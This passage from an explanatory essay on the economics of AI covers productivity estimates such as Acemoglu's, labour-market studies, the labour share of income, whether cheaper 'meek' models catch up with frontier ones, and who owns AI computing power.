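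Scientific research also has weak links. Epoch AI expects physical research to have advanced proportionally less than digital research by 2030. But people have a reason to remove bottlenecks. Once better drug designs are waiting for clinical trials, faster trials become much more valuable, and AI may help speed them up. The weak-link argument is strongest over a few years, when laboratories, laws and habits change little. It would be much weaker if machines could do every task, including physical ones.

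### How much AI adds to output

The best-known low estimate comes from the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu, in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He calculated that AI could affect about 20% of work tasks and that companies would find it profitable to automate 23% of those within ten years, or 4.6% of all tasks. He put the average cost saving on these tasks at about 14%. The gain in productivity is the product:

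$$0.046 \times 0.144 \approx 0.0066$$

or about 0.7% over the whole decade.

The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, describes Acemoglu's result as a claim that AI can automate only 5% of jobs, but the figure is a share of tasks. The think tank contrasts it with a projection by the consultancy McKinsey that activities taking up to 30% of American working hours could be automated by 2030. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because McKinsey's is an upper limit and Acemoglu's is a forecast of what will be profitable to automate.

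Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel replied in *AI and Growth: Where Do We Stand?* (2024) by putting other published estimates into Acemoglu's formula. They got between 0.07 and 1.24 percentage points of extra productivity growth a year, with a median of 0.68. The median adds up to about 7% over a decade, ten times his figure. The formula is hard to fault when changes are small, but its inputs go out of date. Acemoglu's 23% came from a study of computer vision, and his cost savings came from experiments with the chatbots of 2023. He also left out new products and faster research, which matter most to people who expect explosive growth.

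O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, trace most of the disagreement about growth to one assumption. Forecasters who expect explosive growth assume that AI will replace human labour and speed up its own development. Those who expect growth of a few per cent over a decade consider only models like GPT-4 and assume that slow adoption and limited demand will hold back the gains. The dispute is therefore largely about future capabilities, and present economic data can't settle it.

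Studies of AI at work show clear gains on some tasks but little effect overall. In *Generative AI at Work*, Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond found that an AI assistant helped customer-support staff resolve about 15% more problems an hour, and that the least experienced staff gained the most. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations and found that chatbot users saved only about 3% of their working time. Support staff answer similar questions all day, while most jobs combine tasks that AI speeds up and tasks it doesn't.

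These studies used early models, but the AI100 panel still saw no effect in macroeconomic data in November 2026. That month, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* listed a test of six models on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met Epoch's standard for employees. The six included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two with the highest scores on Epoch's capability index.

Official statistics may also miss some of AI's contribution. Epoch AI estimates that American GDP growth is about 0.3 percentage points higher than reported, because the figures leave out value created by companies that design chips and have others manufacture them. The correction is large, but most of it reflects what Nvidia earns from the AI boom, and it provides little evidence of whether Nvidia's customers have become more productive.

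### Jobs and incomes

The clearest sign of harm to workers is among the young. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen studied the payroll records of millions of Americans. They found that since late 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to the least exposed occupations. Employment of older workers in the most exposed occupations held steady or grew. The decline was concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate work rather than to help them do it.

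Critics suggest other causes, such as higher interest rates and the end of a hiring boom in technology. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues compared occupations within the same company, which rules out causes that affected all of a company's jobs equally, but not the possibility that companies hired too many junior programmers in 2021 and then stopped hiring them.

Studies of the whole labour market have found much smaller effects. Humlum and Vestergaard ruled out average effects on earnings or hours larger than 2% in Denmark. In October 2025, Yale's Budget Lab reported no discernible disruption in the United States since ChatGPT's release. These results don't contradict the payroll study. If young people in exposed jobs make up 2% of the workforce, a 13% fall in their number reduces total employment by only about 0.3%, which is easy to miss. Together, the findings mean that AI had harmed at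 most a small group of workers by 2025. Only later data can show whether the harm will spread to others.

AI could also change how income is divided between workers and owners of capital. If the elasticity of substitution $\sigma$ is below 1, computing's share of spending shrinks as it gets cheaper, and more goes to the people who do what computers can't, whereas if $\sigma$ is above 1, nearly everything goes to computing. The weak links that limit growth therefore also protect workers' share, so explosive growth is unlikely to leave the division of income unchanged.

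Workers can earn more even as their share of income shrinks, if total income grows enough. Wages fall if machines take over tasks faster than the economy creates other work, because displaced workers compete for the jobs that are left. Epoch AI calculates that the data centres under construction could run more AI agents than the United States has workers. If an agent could do a whole job, the wage for that job couldn't stay far above the cost of running the agent. Epoch AI's test suggests that agents can't yet do whole jobs.

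Labour's share of income was already falling before language models. In *The Global Decline of the Labor Share* (2014), Loukas Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman estimated that it had dropped by about five percentage points worldwide since the early 1980s, and that cheaper capital goods, above all computers, explained roughly half of the drop. Their explanation requires the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, $\sigma$, to be above 1, but many other studies estimate that it is below 1. David Autor and colleagues instead attribute much of the American decline to "superstar" companies, which take over their markets while spending a small share of their income on wages. If they are right, who gains from AI depends heavily on whether a few companies can stay ahead of their competitors.

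### Whether small models catch up

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that the leaders can't stay far ahead, because extra computing buys less and less. They compare a frontier developer, whose spending on each training run grows 3.57-fold a year, with a "meek" one that always spends $1,000. Both benefit from chips that get 1.4 times as cost-effective and algorithms that get 2.8 times as efficient each year. If error falls as $AC^{-\alpha}$ towards a fixed minimum, and both start with effective compute $C_0$, the gap between them after $t$ years is

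$$A\left[(1.4 \times 2.8)^t\, C_0\right]^{-\alpha} - A\left[(1.4 \times 2.8 \times 3.57)^t\, C_0\right]^{-\alpha}$$

Both terms shrink towards zero. The gap widens at first because the frontier model's error falls faster, then narrows as that error nears its minimum and can fall little further. With the paper's values, $A = 1070$, $\alpha = 0.155$ and $C_0 = 10^{20}$ FLOP, the gap peaks after a little over three years.

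A year later, several of the same researchers showed how much this depends on the measure. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, prove that the gap always closes on any measure with an upper limit, such as the percentage of correct answers. On a measure without one, it closes only if performance grows extremely slowly, more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. Task length grows much faster than that. The table applies the estimate by Whitfill and colleagues, that time horizons rise as compute to the power 0.45, to the same two developers:

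| Years | Frontier spending, relative to meek | Gap in prediction error | Frontier time horizon, relative to meek |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 45 | 0.20 | 6 |
| 10 | 340,000 | 0.09 | 310 |
| 20 | 110 billion | 0.01 | 94,000 |

After 20 years, the two models predict text almost equally well, but the frontier model can complete tasks 94,000 times as long as the other can. Which measure matters depends on the user. Fogelson and colleagues describe two software engineers. One checks an AI's code every few hours and wants fewer mistakes in each batch, so a small model will eventually be good enough. The other wants the AI to work alone for as long as possible and will always prefer the larger model. In chess, a cheap phone can already beat the world champion, so most players gain nothing from a stronger engine.

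The 20-year row is unrealistic because the frontier developer would have to spend about as much as the world produces in a year. If its budget stopped growing earlier, the gap in error would close sooner and the ratio of time horizons would stop rising.

The assumption that both developers benefit equally from better algorithms is more doubtful. Many of the largest gains appear only in large training runs, and companies keep some methods secret. Fogelson and colleagues reply that the gap on a bounded measure still closes eventually, as long as small developers make some progress. That is correct, but closing the gap could take a very long time. If the meek developer got cheaper chips but no better algorithms, the gap in error would peak at 0.55 after about six years and still be 0.30 after 20.

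The evidence so far is mixed. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson found that, on a broad test of knowledge, the best models in a fixed price range had closed most of the gap with the best models at any price. The gap for the best models of a fixed size, though, seemed constant or growing. Gundlach and colleagues also found that in November 2025, models that anyone can download offered the best value at low and medium prices, while proprietary models had the lowest error rates.

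Even a small lead can be worth a lot if a contract goes to whichever model is best. Tabarrok thinks the threat from open models is smaller than it looks, because frontier companies also keep cutting the price of any given level of performance. But customers can also switch easily between frontier companies. Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* points out that large profits are hard to sustain when a lead lasts only a few months, which fits Nordhaus's finding.

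Cheap copies of last year's models also spread their dangers. If even a moderately good model can help someone make a weapon, small developers will eventually build models that good too, and restricting the frontier companies would only delay this.

### Who owns the computers

Few organisations can afford to build AI, whatever happens to the price of using it. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of training frontier models rises 3.5-fold a year, so a developer whose budget only doubles each year soon falls behind. Konstantin Pilz and colleagues found in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) that companies' share of the computing power in their dataset rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025, with governments and universities holding most of the rest. The United States had about 75% of the total and China 15%, though the dataset covered only 10% to 20% of the world's capacity.

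The gap between those two countries is large even at the level of single data centres. By November 2026, the largest known AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, had the equivalent of 1.5 million H100 chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of that capacity, or roughly 100,000 H100s. It expects Huawei's systems to improve substantially by 2030, but American export controls limit the company's best ways of catching up. A country with few chips can still use cheap models, so it may fall further behind in building AI than in using it.

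Other countries supply labour and materials but own little of the result. O'Neill and colleagues describe a supply chain that relies on insecure data work in poorer countries, while a few companies in rich ones capture the value. They argue that wealth taxes and a universal basic income would be needed if AI replaced most labour. Consumers would still receive Nordhaus's 98% of the gains through cheaper goods, but those without wages would need another source of income to buy them.

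Lower prices also don't help people who can't access AI. The International Telecommunication Union estimated that 2.2 billion people were still offline in 2025. About 94% of people in high-income countries used the internet, compared with 23% in low-income countries. For people who are offline, the costs of electricity, a device and a connection matter much more than the price of a token, and none of these costs is falling 13-fold a year.
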